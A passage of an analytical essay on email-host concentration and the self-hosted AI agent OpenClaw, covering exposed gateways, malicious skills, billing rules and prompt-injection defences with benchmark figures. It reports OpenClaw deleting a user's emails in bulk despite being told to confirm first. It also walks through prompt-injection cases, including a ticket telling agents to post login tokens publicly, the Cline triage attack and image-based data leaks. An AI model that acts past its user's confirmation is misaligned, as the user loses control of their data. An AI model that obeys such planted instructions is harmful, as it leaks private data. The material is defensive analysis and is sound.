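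Spam also makes work for the receiver, and this could show up in MX records. Anyone who runs a mail server has to filter out junk and phishing, and a large provider does that for its customers. But an organisation can buy filtering separately by putting a gateway in front of its own server. Liu and colleagues found that gateway companies gained customers between 2017 and 2021, among both popular and random domains. An owner troubled only by spam could therefore keep running the mailboxes and outsource the filtering, the sending or both. Those who moved everything probably wanted something else as well, perhaps just fewer systems to maintain.

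The authentication rules of 2024 seem too easy to meet to have driven many people out of running their own mail servers. Berezin counted 458,467 domains with a DMARC record in July 2026 and saw a clear jump when Google and Yahoo introduced their requirements. Only 46.9% of those domains had a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing mail, down 0.44 points in 30 days. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, sets a policy of no action on failing mail and gives no address for reports. Pasting one line of text into a domain's settings is enough to publish it.

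DMARC is less common among less popular domains. DMARCguard puts adoption at 30.4% and enforcement at 12.8% across its 5.5 million domains. Customers of the large hosts do better than average. According to Palisade figures published in an Internet Society article and adjusted for popularity, 68.3% of Microsoft 365 domains with a DMARC record enforce a policy, as do 62.1% of those at Google. The hosts may make setup easier, but companies that pay for these services may also have more technical staff, and the article warns against attributing the difference to the hosts.

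In W3Techs' *Historical quarterly trends in the usage statistics of email server providers* (2025), Google and Microsoft together provided email servers for 30.9% of sites in January 2024, just before the bulk-sender rules took effect. Their share was 29.6% that October and 30.2% in November 2025. These figures give no sign that stricter demands on senders pushed domains towards the two largest hosts. This is a weak test, though, because a bulk sender can comply by fixing its DNS records or hiring a sending service, without changing its mail host.

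### Other reasons to move

Running a mail server takes money and staff time even if every message arrives. Somebody has to install updates, make backups, add storage as mailboxes fill and respond when the server fails at night. Henze and colleagues name lower cost, less maintenance and easier scaling as the main reasons for moving mail servers to the cloud, and treat protection against spam and attacks as a separate service.

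Bundling may matter more than any of these. A company that subscribes to Microsoft 365 for Word, Excel and Teams usually gets mailboxes in the same package, so running its own mail server would be an extra expense. A small business may get an email address with its website and never choose a mail host. Bundling with office software would be consistent with Microsoft's rapid growth in the European data, although those data don't cover motives.

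Self-hosters who gave up can account for only part of the concentration, according to figures from Liu and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2021, the five largest companies' share of popular domains rose by 8.9 percentage points, while the self-hosted share fell by 3.8. At least 5.1 points of the gain must therefore have come from smaller hosts or from domains whose mail server did not answer. Of the self-hosted domains that switched, a little over a quarter went to Google or Microsoft. Most of the others went to smaller providers or no longer had a mail server that the scan could reach.

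Poor deliverability could also drive customers from small hosts to large ones. But domain owners who use a small host already avoid the work of running a server, and they share the reputation of a company that sends mail every day. The argument from sender volume is therefore much weaker for them than for someone who runs a server and sends five messages a day.

### Universities behind the same filters

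Universities provide the nearest thing to a natural experiment. *Heads in the Clouds* (Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues, 2021) tracked the mail hosts of universities in seven countries from 2015 to 2021. In 2020, five companies received mail for 78% of US research universities. In June 2021, cloud services, including security gateways, received mail for 68% of British universities and 53% of Dutch ones, but only 8% of French and 2% of German ones.

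German and British universities send mail to the same Gmail and Outlook inboxes and face much the same spam. Filters could treat their mail somewhat differently, but hardly enough to produce such a gap. Fiebig and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in academic culture and in how each country runs its universities. Among Dutch universities, Utrecht said it was moving staff and students to Microsoft to create a common platform and improve security, and Nyenrode wanted to unify its IT. Eindhoven cited a government letter to parliament reporting that negotiations had resolved privacy concerns about Microsoft's cloud products. Legal worries about privacy had apparently held some universities back, and Microsoft's share rose once those worries eased.

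None of these stated reasons concerns the delivery of outgoing mail, although "security" may well include filtering incoming mail. The German figures show that large organisations can keep running their own mail, and the British figures show that many give it up for other reasons. Both are weak evidence about someone with a single rented server, however. A university has an old domain, a steady flow of mail and technical staff, so sender reputation causes it little trouble in any country.

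Among ordinary popular domains, the choice of email provider also varies by country. Liu and colleagues found that in 2021 Google or Microsoft received the mail for 65% of the popular domains under Brazil's country code, compared with 39.3% of the whole sample. The leading providers in China and Russia were local companies, Tencent and Yandex respectively. Local competition and national rules are plausible explanations for these differences, which are hard to attribute to filters at the big American inboxes.

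### Web hosting as a comparison

Web hosting can show how much concentration occurs without sender reputation, because a new site does not need months of good behaviour before browsers will load its pages. If reputation were the main cause of concentration in email, web hosting should be clearly less concentrated than email.

By these counts, email is no more concentrated than web hosting. In *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation*, Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues (2021) studied about 150 million domains under 19 top-level domains, such as .com and .nl. Five American companies hosted more than a third of them. In Rob's count, five years later and over a different set of domains, the five largest mail hosts had 32.7%. Country domains mostly used local web hosts, much as Seijsener found for email. One would expect this if many small businesses get both services from the same company.

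Web hosting is more concentrated among popular sites, as email hosting is. Wang, MacMillan and colleagues (2021) found in *A First Look at the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* that five companies served the home pages of about 62% of the 10,000 most popular sites. The five largest mail hosts had a 49.0% share of Liu and colleagues' sample in the same year, though that sample reached much further down the popularity rankings.

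Parked domains also distort these figures, and one decision by a large company can move millions of them at once. Between 2020 and 2021, 17 million parked domains, all at a single IP address, moved from Cloudflare to Google, which made Google the largest web host in the data. A web count may also attribute a site to a delivery network such as Cloudflare when the site's own server sits behind it, just as an MX count attributes email to a gateway. The comparison shows that email is not obviously more concentrated than web hosting, but it is too rough to measure a small difference.

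Web hosting also faces security pressure. Wang and colleagues note that delivery networks protect sites against floods of malicious traffic, as well as making them faster and easier to set up. Absorbing such a flood takes spare capacity that a small host may not have. Comparing email with web hosting therefore excludes the effect of sender reputation, but not this other security advantage of size. The comparison is evidence against the claim that spam filters concentrated email, but much weaker evidence against the broader idea that the need for defence favours large operators.

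### How much spam can explain

Spam defence probably explains much about who runs a sending server, but little about why Google and Microsoft became the largest mail hosts. A person who gives up on delivering mail from a single address needs a host with a decent reputation, but that host need not be Google or Microsoft. Zone, with about 37,000 Estonian domains, and many other regional hosts have kept or gained customers while using the same email system. This suggests that an operator far smaller than Google can offer an acceptable service, though it does not prove that these hosts' mail always arrives.

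These counts are least complete for the people most exposed to reputation filters. Lists of popular domains contain mostly organisations and would rarely include a personal domain used only for email. In the random .com sample, the self-hosted share of 0.3% is probably too low, because the method misses some rented servers. But even if the true share were several times higher and filters had driven away an equal number of people, the two groups together would still be far too small to account for the combined share of the largest hosts. The overall figures would look almost the same even if filters had ended self-hosting for most of the individuals who tried it.

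## OpenClaw: the first year of a widely used self-hosted agent

People who host their own email are too few to show up in counts of domains, but thousands of people were already running the self-hosted agent OpenClaw in January 2026, eight months before Meta and OpenAI launched Muse and dots. OpenClaw's first year is therefore a useful test of whether security problems lead people to stop hosting their own agents.

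Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the software on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January it had become Clawdbot, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a trademark complaint. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot, disliked that name and settled on OpenClaw three days later. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take charge of the project. The foundation launched in July, with the software company Red Hat as a founding member.

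### From a chat message to an action

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the user's machine. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the user writes to the agent in an ordinary chat app such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and that the agent can run programs and write code on the machine. A feature called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals, so it can act when nobody has written to it.

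A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, for a job such as managing a calendar. Users can download skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. The agent can also extend itself by installing skills or changing its own code, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Anyone who takes over the gateway can get the agent's model key, its credentials for mail and other services, and the user's files.

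The owner manages the gateway through a web page. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that, by default, only a browser on the same machine can open that page. Someone who runs the agent on a rented server needs another way to reach the page, and OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel. Many people put the page directly on the public internet instead.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that companies often take ideas from open-source projects like OpenClaw, or build their own agents directly on the code. A hosted agent may therefore have some of OpenClaw's weaknesses, though the company hosting it can fix them for all its users at once.

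### Stars, downloads and running copies

By early March 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub. ClawSpiral's *State of OpenClaw 2026* (2026) reported 368,000 stars and 12 million downloads in mid-May, and Use Apify's *What Is OpenClaw?* reported about 389,000 stars on 9 September. The project gained 121,000 stars in the eleven weeks to mid-May, but only about 21,000 in the next seventeen.

Neither stars nor downloads measure use well. A star is a bookmark that few people bother to remove, and one person who installs every update can account for many downloads. The slowdown probably means that most interested developers had already heard of OpenClaw, and it does not show that they stopped using it.

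Internet scans count only the running copies that respond to connections from the public internet. Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, saw the number of exposed gateways rise from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week. Bitsight's researcher Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 over 13 days. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that a third security company found more than 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning, and that the total kept rising. CyberDesserts searched Censys's data again at the end of March for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

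| Count | Date in 2026 | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard, first day | Early February | More than 40,000 |
| SecurityScorecard, later total | February | 135,000 |
| CyberDesserts, from Censys data | 31 March | 63,070 |

Some owners surely closed their gateways, but the scan figures do not show that total exposure fell. CyberDesserts concluded that it had fallen by about 53% since February as people heeded the warnings, but it compared scans from two different companies. The count from Censys data nearly tripled between January and March, although the search terms also changed. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a much larger figure from other reports, about 500,000 in late March. That is roughly eight times the Censys count for the same period and needs better support before anyone relies on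 it.

### What the scans say about safety and location

Most of the exposed gateways that Censys found still required a secret token for access. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of exposed instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, which would let an attacker run commands on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* cited the same company's research but reported that 63% were vulnerable. The difference may come from the date or the definition, but it is too large to treat either percentage as settled. The magazine also reported that the 40,214 instances shared 28,663 addresses, so a count of instances overstates the number of separate machines.

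Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found that outsiders could read an agent's whole configuration file, including every credential it used, through a badly configured gateway's page. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that he found hundreds of these servers online. An intruder could read months of private messages, write to the owner's contacts and change what the owner saw.

The scans also show that about half of the March instances ran on three Chinese clouds, with 14,000 at Tencent, about 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. Others ran on providers such as DigitalOcean, Hetzner and Google Cloud. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) likewise notes that people commonly run OpenClaw on cloud virtual machines.

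The true share in the cloud is probably lower, because home routers normally block connections from outside and the scans therefore miss most agents on a laptop or a Mac mini. Still, the data show that tens of thousands of people who controlled their own harness had already put it on a large company's machines. They may just have wanted an agent that stayed on all night. If websites began to restrict traffic from data-centre addresses, these users would be affected even though they run their own software, much as a mail server can have its messages blocked because nearby addresses send spam.

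A managed host could prevent most accidental exposure by configuring the gateway properly for all its customers. Software that made safe remote access the easiest option could also prevent much of it while users kept hosting their own agents.

With email, abuse by some senders led receivers to distrust others. Most of the harm from OpenClaw fell on its own users, so shops and websites had little reason to care. That could change if criminals used captured agents against other people. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard thought it "pretty safe to say" that somebody would try to build a botnet from exposed instances. At the end of March, according to CyberDesserts, 9,993 addresses were probing the port that OpenClaw uses, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so some of the probes may have been aimed at them.

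### Malicious skills and a poisoned update

*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reports an audit of every skill on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 of the 2,857 skills malicious, or about 12%, and traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign. About two weeks later, by 16 February, it had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills, which was more than double the number but a share below 8%. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the early weeks were malicious.

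These are shares of the skills available. A malicious skill that nobody installed counts as much as one with a thousand users, so a typical user's chance of encountering one could be much lower or higher than 12%.

Some harmless-looking skills handled secrets unsafely. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found that 283 (7.1%) exposed API keys, tokens or passwords to the language model. If the user rents a model hosted elsewhere, those secrets leave the user's machine with the rest of the prompt.

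Better checks on the marketplace would address both problems, wherever the harness runs. Phone apps are a precedent, since Apple or Google reviews them before they run on people's own devices. Koi released a tool that checks skills before installation, and in June OpenClaw announced work with NVIDIA on skill security. If users came to rely on a single reviewer, that reviewer would control which skills were approved, but users could still host their own agents.

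One attack installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of systems without their owners' consent. The coding assistant Cline used an AI model to sort incoming problem reports on GitHub. In late January, an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction for that model, a case of prompt injection. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update.

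The fault lay in Cline's automated handling of reports and releases, so running OpenClaw on a company's servers would not have prevented the incident. If anything, it shows a danger of central suppliers, because one compromised update reached thousands of machines whose owners had reason to trust it.

OpenClaw could also do damage with no attacker involved. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told it to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her inbox in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to rush to the Mac mini it was running on. A hosted agent could make the same mistake, though a good host might provide a stop button that works from anywhere.

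### Official limits and company bans

On 11 March 2026, Chinese authorities barred government agencies and state-run enterprises from installing OpenClaw on office devices. They told bank employees to declare existing installations for a security review. CyberDesserts reports that the restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks. The restrictions did not apply to private use in general.

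Other parts of the Chinese state were encouraging OpenClaw at the same time. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidised companies that built on it, and people queued to have it installed at events outside Tencent's headquarters. The March rules kept OpenClaw out of sensitive offices but left a large market for it elsewhere. They did not cover the virtual machines of developers and start-ups, which made up most of the instances on Chinese clouds at the end of that month.

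Many companies reached a similar view on their own. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, writes that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default, and that use of persistent agents remains limited. Lin was announcing a product meant to solve that problem and cites no survey, so "most" is an impression. Other companies evidently saw demand for enforcement. *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes how CrowdStrike's security software can list staff machines with OpenClaw installed and find a company's exposed gateways.

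A company that bans a self-hosted agent in this way will not necessarily adopt a hosted one. An IT department that objects to software reading the company's mail may object just as strongly to Muse, which would also send that mail to an outside company.

In February Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw's security risk to a virus, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on OpenClaw. Nadella's warning may well have been sincere, since Microsoft's engineers can isolate the software in ways that a typical user cannot.

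Private users face a milder version of the same problem. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs that too many people install OpenClaw on a personal device without a virtual machine, an isolated network or strict firewall rules. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line, which is most people.

### The model suppliers' rules

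Self-hosters also depended on companies that could cut off their access to models. Many had connected OpenClaw to a flat-rate subscription, which was far cheaper than paying for each request through an API key.

Google was the first to act, suspending OpenClaw users from Antigravity, its AI coding platform, in February. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* explains that the users had signed in through Antigravity to use Gemini models at a subsidised price, which broke Google's terms of service. Some customers also reported temporary trouble with Gmail. Google later said it would automatically restore all affected accounts.

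Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind attributed the suspensions to "malicious usage" that had badly degraded the service for others. The suspended users had drawn on cheap capacity through an unapproved program, which is milder than the phrase suggests. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* pointed out that Google was also closing off a way for a project close to OpenAI to use its best models. Competition may have made the decision easier, though that is an inference from the timing.

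On 4 April, Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering outside harnesses such as OpenClaw, though they still covered Anthropic's own Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The Hacker News user firloop posted Anthropic's email to customers in *Tell HN*. Customers who wanted to keep using outside harnesses would have to pay for the extra usage. Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. It wrote that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems" and that capacity had to go first to customers using its own products.

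Capacity and cost are hard to separate here. The Next Web (2026) estimated that one OpenClaw instance running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at API prices, while the most expensive plan it described cost $200 a month. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports a much smaller bill for its analyst, who still found it unacceptable at $25 to $50 a day without the subscription, or $750 to $1,500 over a month of daily use.

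An estimate from the code editor company Zed (2026) helps reconcile the two. Zed calculated that Claude subscriptions had been giving agent users 15 to 30 times as much use as the same money bought through the API. At that rate, a $200 plan would provide at most $3,000 to $6,000 of use a month at API prices, and an agent consuming $1,000 a day would exhaust it within a week. The Next Web's figures therefore describe an extreme load that the plan's limits would soon have stopped. But even the analyst's lighter use cost several times the price of the plan.

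Commenters on firloop's post disagreed about Anthropic's reason. One argued that the plans already had five-hour and weekly limits, which Anthropic could have lowered if capacity were the problem, and that it really wanted to keep people on its own tools. Another replied that a flat price works only if most customers leave much of their allowance unused, and that an OpenClaw user might consume six to eight times as much as a person. If so, limits alone would not protect Anthropic, but that does not explain why a heavy user of Claude Code should pay less than an equally heavy user of OpenClaw.

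The rule proved hard to apply. Later in April, Peter Steinberger wrote on Hacker News that an Anthropic employee had publicly allowed OpenClaw to work through Claude's command-line program. He said he had turned off OpenClaw's heartbeat for users who ran it this way, to save tokens. He added that Anthropic still blocked parts of the text OpenClaw sent to the model, and that people were getting around the block by changing a few names.

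In May, Anthropic proposed a compromise. From 15 June, outside tools would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, and any further use would be billed at API prices. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that OpenAI courted the affected customers. Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* suggests unexpectedly strong opposition as one possible reason. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), outside apps still draw on subscription limits for now.

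A self-hoster can again use OpenClaw with a Claude subscription by signing in to Claude Code on the same machine. OpenClaw's guide to setting up Claude, *Anthropic*, also lists subscription options from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. It warns that Anthropic's billing can change without any change to OpenClaw.

Companies that offer agents to others have less freedom. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* bars them from adding a Claude login to their own apps or sending customers' requests through subscription accounts. They may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code if each customer signs in and pays separately, but to supply the model themselves, they have to use the API. These rules can currently favour someone who runs OpenClaw at home over a small managed host, and they favour Anthropic's own agents over both.

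Google and Anthropic objected to the harness, and would have applied the same rule to a copy of OpenClaw on a large host's servers as to one on a laptop. They knew who their customers were and had already been paid, unlike an email receiver that refuses unknown senders because it fears spam. Customers could avoid the rule by changing model supplier, which is much easier than persuading Gmail to accept a new server.

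### Managed hosts and safer software

Managed hosting let people keep using OpenClaw without maintaining it. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai had announced services based on it by March, and Cloudflare's Moltworker runs it on Cloudflare's network. Ampere.sh's *OpenClaw For Enterprise* advertises a choice between self-hosting and a fully managed service. Red Hat (2026) lets developers try OpenClaw in an online sandbox, using their own key for the model of their choice. The sandbox hosts the harness, but users still pay for the model and remain subject to its supplier's rules. Despite demand for managed hosting, one service, KiloClaw, has closed to new users.

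Other developers tried to make self-hosting safer. In March NVIDIA announced NemoClaw, which restricts what an agent can do and where it can send data. Red Hat's *Friday Five* (2026) reported in May that Sally O'Malley, a Red Hat engineer who helps maintain OpenClaw, had since released Tank OS, an open-source tool for deploying agents more safely. Among smaller rivals, NanoClaw runs agents in containers, which isolate them from the rest of the machine. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* describes another harness, which has a built-in sandbox (a restricted space for running untrusted code) and about 33,000 GitHub stars. OpenClaw has more than ten times as many, so safety alone has not won over most of the audience.

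OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August with faster installation, a redesigned interface and cloud sessions that several people can share. It drew criticism for its defaults. The sandbox is off unless the user turns it on, passwords and API keys in the secret store are not encrypted on disk, and shared sessions have no firm boundaries between users' files or networks. The release made OpenClaw easier to install for people who were less likely to know which settings to change. A large host has an advantage here because its customers don't need to configure these protections themselves. *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups in October, which would at least help users recover from mistakes.

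The most substantial response to the bans is OpenClaw Enterprise, which the foundation announced on 29 September. OpenAI started the project and donated it to the foundation, which developed it further with Red Hat and NVIDIA. Organisations can run it free of charge on their own infrastructure. The software separates trusted from untrusted work, runs agents in sandboxes, sets detailed permissions and keeps records for auditors. It also lets organisations replace the model, harness or sandbox with another supplier's.

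Lin describes the current version as suitable for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due by the end of the year. Red Hat and OpenAI are testing it. At OpenAI, an agent called Androidclaw investigates broken software builds and can write and merge a fix. Both companies helped build the platform and have plenty of engineers to look after it, so these pilots are an easier test than one in an ordinary company's IT department would be.

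To an employee, an agent on this platform is hosted, because the employer runs the harness and sets its permissions. But thousands of employers could each run their own, much as most German universities still run their own email. The backers also have commercial reasons to want this, since NVIDIA can profit from selling chips and Red Hat from selling support when organisations run agents themselves.

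Security fears kept OpenClaw out of many offices and gave managed hosts a selling point. They also led to much work on self-hosted software, some of it funded by large companies. As a result, organisations with technical staff may get a self-hosted agent that their security teams can accept. Individuals have gained less, because using OpenClaw safely still depends on settings that many of them will never open.

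It is unclear how many OpenClaw users moved to a managed host. Star and download counts do not distinguish self-hosted from hosted use, and scans do not distinguish a server rented by a user from one run by a managed service. Model suppliers could come closest to an answer because they can see whether OpenClaw requests come from home connections or data centres. A steady shift towards data centres after each security scare would be the first direct sign that fear was causing users to move. Even then, suppliers would need to ask the hosting companies which customers still ran the software themselves.

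## Prompt injection: what a large host can and cannot fix

An OpenClaw user can close an exposed gateway or delete a malicious skill. Prompt injection is harder to eliminate because it exploits how language models process text, and the models behind hosted agents work the same way. A large host may still block more attacks than a self-hoster can, or repair the damage sooner. Whether that draws people to large hosts depends on how much of the same protection they can get by self-hosting.

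### One stream of text

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, explains that a language model works by extending one long document. The harness adds the user's request and whatever the agent fetches to that document. It may attach a note that a fetched email is for information only, but the note is more text in the same document, so it lowers the risk of prompt injection without removing it.

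Database software solved a similar problem by accepting commands and data through separate channels, but language models have no channel guaranteed to hold only data. Developers can train a model to distrust outside content, with uneven results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely gave in to attacks made directly in the chat, but did so more often with attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Personal agents mostly face the second kind, since their users have little reason to attack them.

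An injected instruction does the most harm when the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". *Agentic AI and Security* describes a case in which a company's internal task tracker automatically copied in support requests from the public. An attacker submitted a request instructing any agent that read it to look for login tokens and post them in a comment visible to outsiders. An employee could trigger the attack just by asking an agent to look through the tickets.

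Most useful personal agents read their owner's mail, receive messages from strangers, and can send replies or open web pages. Even an agent that cannot send mail may leak data by loading an image, because the image's web address can carry the data to the attacker's server. None of this depends on which machine runs the model.

### Leaks through the application

*Local models do not stop data exfiltration*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama's chat window displayed web code in the model's answers as a live page, so an attacker who could influence an answer could make the window send data to an outside server. The result would have been the same whether the model ran on the user's computer or in Alibaba's cloud. The remedy was to make the chat window show such code as plain text or block its network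 requests.

PromptArmor lists 20 vulnerabilities it found in AI applications and attributes none of them to where the model ran. Ten involved approval steps that were weak or that an attacker could bypass. Nine involved the way the application displayed the model's output. Nine of the 20 were in products from large companies, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub.

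PromptArmor sells monitoring for such flaws and chose the cases mainly from business software, so the list cannot show whether hosted applications leak more often than self-hosted ones. It does show that data can leak even when the model runs locally. Running a model locally removes a different risk, that an outside company will store the prompts or suffer a breach, but the owner then has to guard against problems such as malicious code in a downloaded model file.

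### Defences that run anywhere

Some of the strongest defences don't require a large user base. Containers like NanoClaw's are free and can also restrict an agent's network access. They limit what an attacker can reach, but how much they help depends on what the owner puts in them. If a container holds a password and the agent inside it browses untrusted sites, an injected instruction can still make the agent send the password out.

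Narrow permissions work in a similar way. An agent that only needs to know when its owner is free can have read-only access to the calendar and no access to the mail. *Agentic AI and Security* also recommends granting access to sensitive systems only for as long as a task needs it, and keeping a list of sites the agent may read. Such a list is practical for a programmer who needs a few manuals, but less so for someone looking for the cheapest hotel in Lisbon.

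Another approach keeps planning apart from untrusted text. Suppose an agent has to book a flight around its owner's meetings. One session, which has no web access, reads the calendar and produces two dates and a city. Another session receives only those details, searches the web, and returns a flight number, a time and a price. The harness rejects anything that does not fit those fields, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. A final session makes the booking after the owner approves it. A malicious travel page could still trick the agent into recommending a bad flight, but it could not obtain the owner's calendar, because the session that reads the page never receives it.

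This design works better for errands than for correspondence. An agent that sorts an inbox reads private messages alongside messages from strangers, so the owner has to restrict what data it can send out. The agent might draft replies without sending them, and the harness would have to stop it from loading images or opening links by itself. Many people would find such an agent less useful.

Confirmation steps are also easy to add. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a written policy on when to stop and ask the user cut its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The newer GPT-6 Astra was already more careful, and the policy reduced its overall rate of bad outcomes only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests covered careless actions in general, so they are indirect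 evidence about injection.

A self-hoster could write a similar policy in an afternoon. But the model has to follow it, and an injected instruction may cause the model to ignore it. Having the harness hold back a payment until the user clicks a button is safer, provided that the harness actually waits for the click. In one of PromptArmor's cases, the note-taking service Notion applied an agent's edit, including outside content, before the user had accepted it.

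### Defences that improve with scale

Finding new attacks takes many people or a lot of computing. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers rarely can, but an attempt counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user.

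Individuals could not organise such tests themselves, but they can benefit from them because model makers train on the findings. OpenAI, for example, trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The resulting resistance is part of the model, so people who rent that model for a harness they run at home get it too.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red against its hosted agent, dots. In each of 100 runs, the agent received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. GPT-Red then refined single emails in response to the agent's behaviour, and all 2,638 attempts failed. These results are impressive, but 100 runs without a successful attack are still compatible with an attacker succeeding in up to about 3% of such runs, and the model had trained against the same kind of attacker. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures.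 OpenAI responded by changing the confirmation policy, which it could do for every user at once. It reports that the remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

A host can also add filters around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In a setting called auto mode, a separate classifier also blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic measured how often attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with and without these safeguards.

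| Setting | How the attacks were made | Success, safeguards off | Success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger attacker with longer, more varied training | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer screen, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
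| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Expert attacks written against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |

The safeguards help a great deal in coding, but with the probes on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 200 tries in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker's advantages unrealistic, because it practised on the same scenarios used in the test and a real target might notice 200 attempts. The perfect score in browsing came from an easier test, in which the attackers could not adapt to the new model.

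Even so, agents have become much harder to hijack. In February, VentureBeat reported that an attacker given 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer screen succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. In September, attackers given 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios. The two tests may differ in detail, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Recent results make Willison's 2025 expectation that nobody could build a safe agent inside a web browser look too pessimistic, at least for ordinary attackers. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

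Central control can also introduce a weakness. To prevent misuse for hacking, Anthropic passes some requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Coding tasks often triggered this switch, and the older model was more vulnerable to prompt injection. With the stronger attacker, every successful coding attack went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. The precaution against hacking therefore increased the risk from prompt injection for everyone whose requests Anthropic diverted. Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

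Self-hosters who rent Fable 5.1 get the same trained model but may not get the same filters. Anthropic runs the probes in many of its own products, and auto mode is a feature of those products. OpenClaw users would need an equivalent in their own harness. This gives the hosted agent an advantage, though a company could sell such a filter as a separate service, as with spam filtering.

### Closed and open-weight models

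Gray Swan turned the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that can be used to compare companies. Anthropic's version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models. The main measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic reported 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among the other companies' models it listed, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Two days later, OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

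Such figures go out of date quickly. When Opus 5 launched, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% on this benchmark, but Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%. In between, the benchmark had gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and Anthropic had begun testing with its misuse filters on. A host that keeps testing against new attacks will learn of such changes sooner than someone who chooses a model once and leaves it running.

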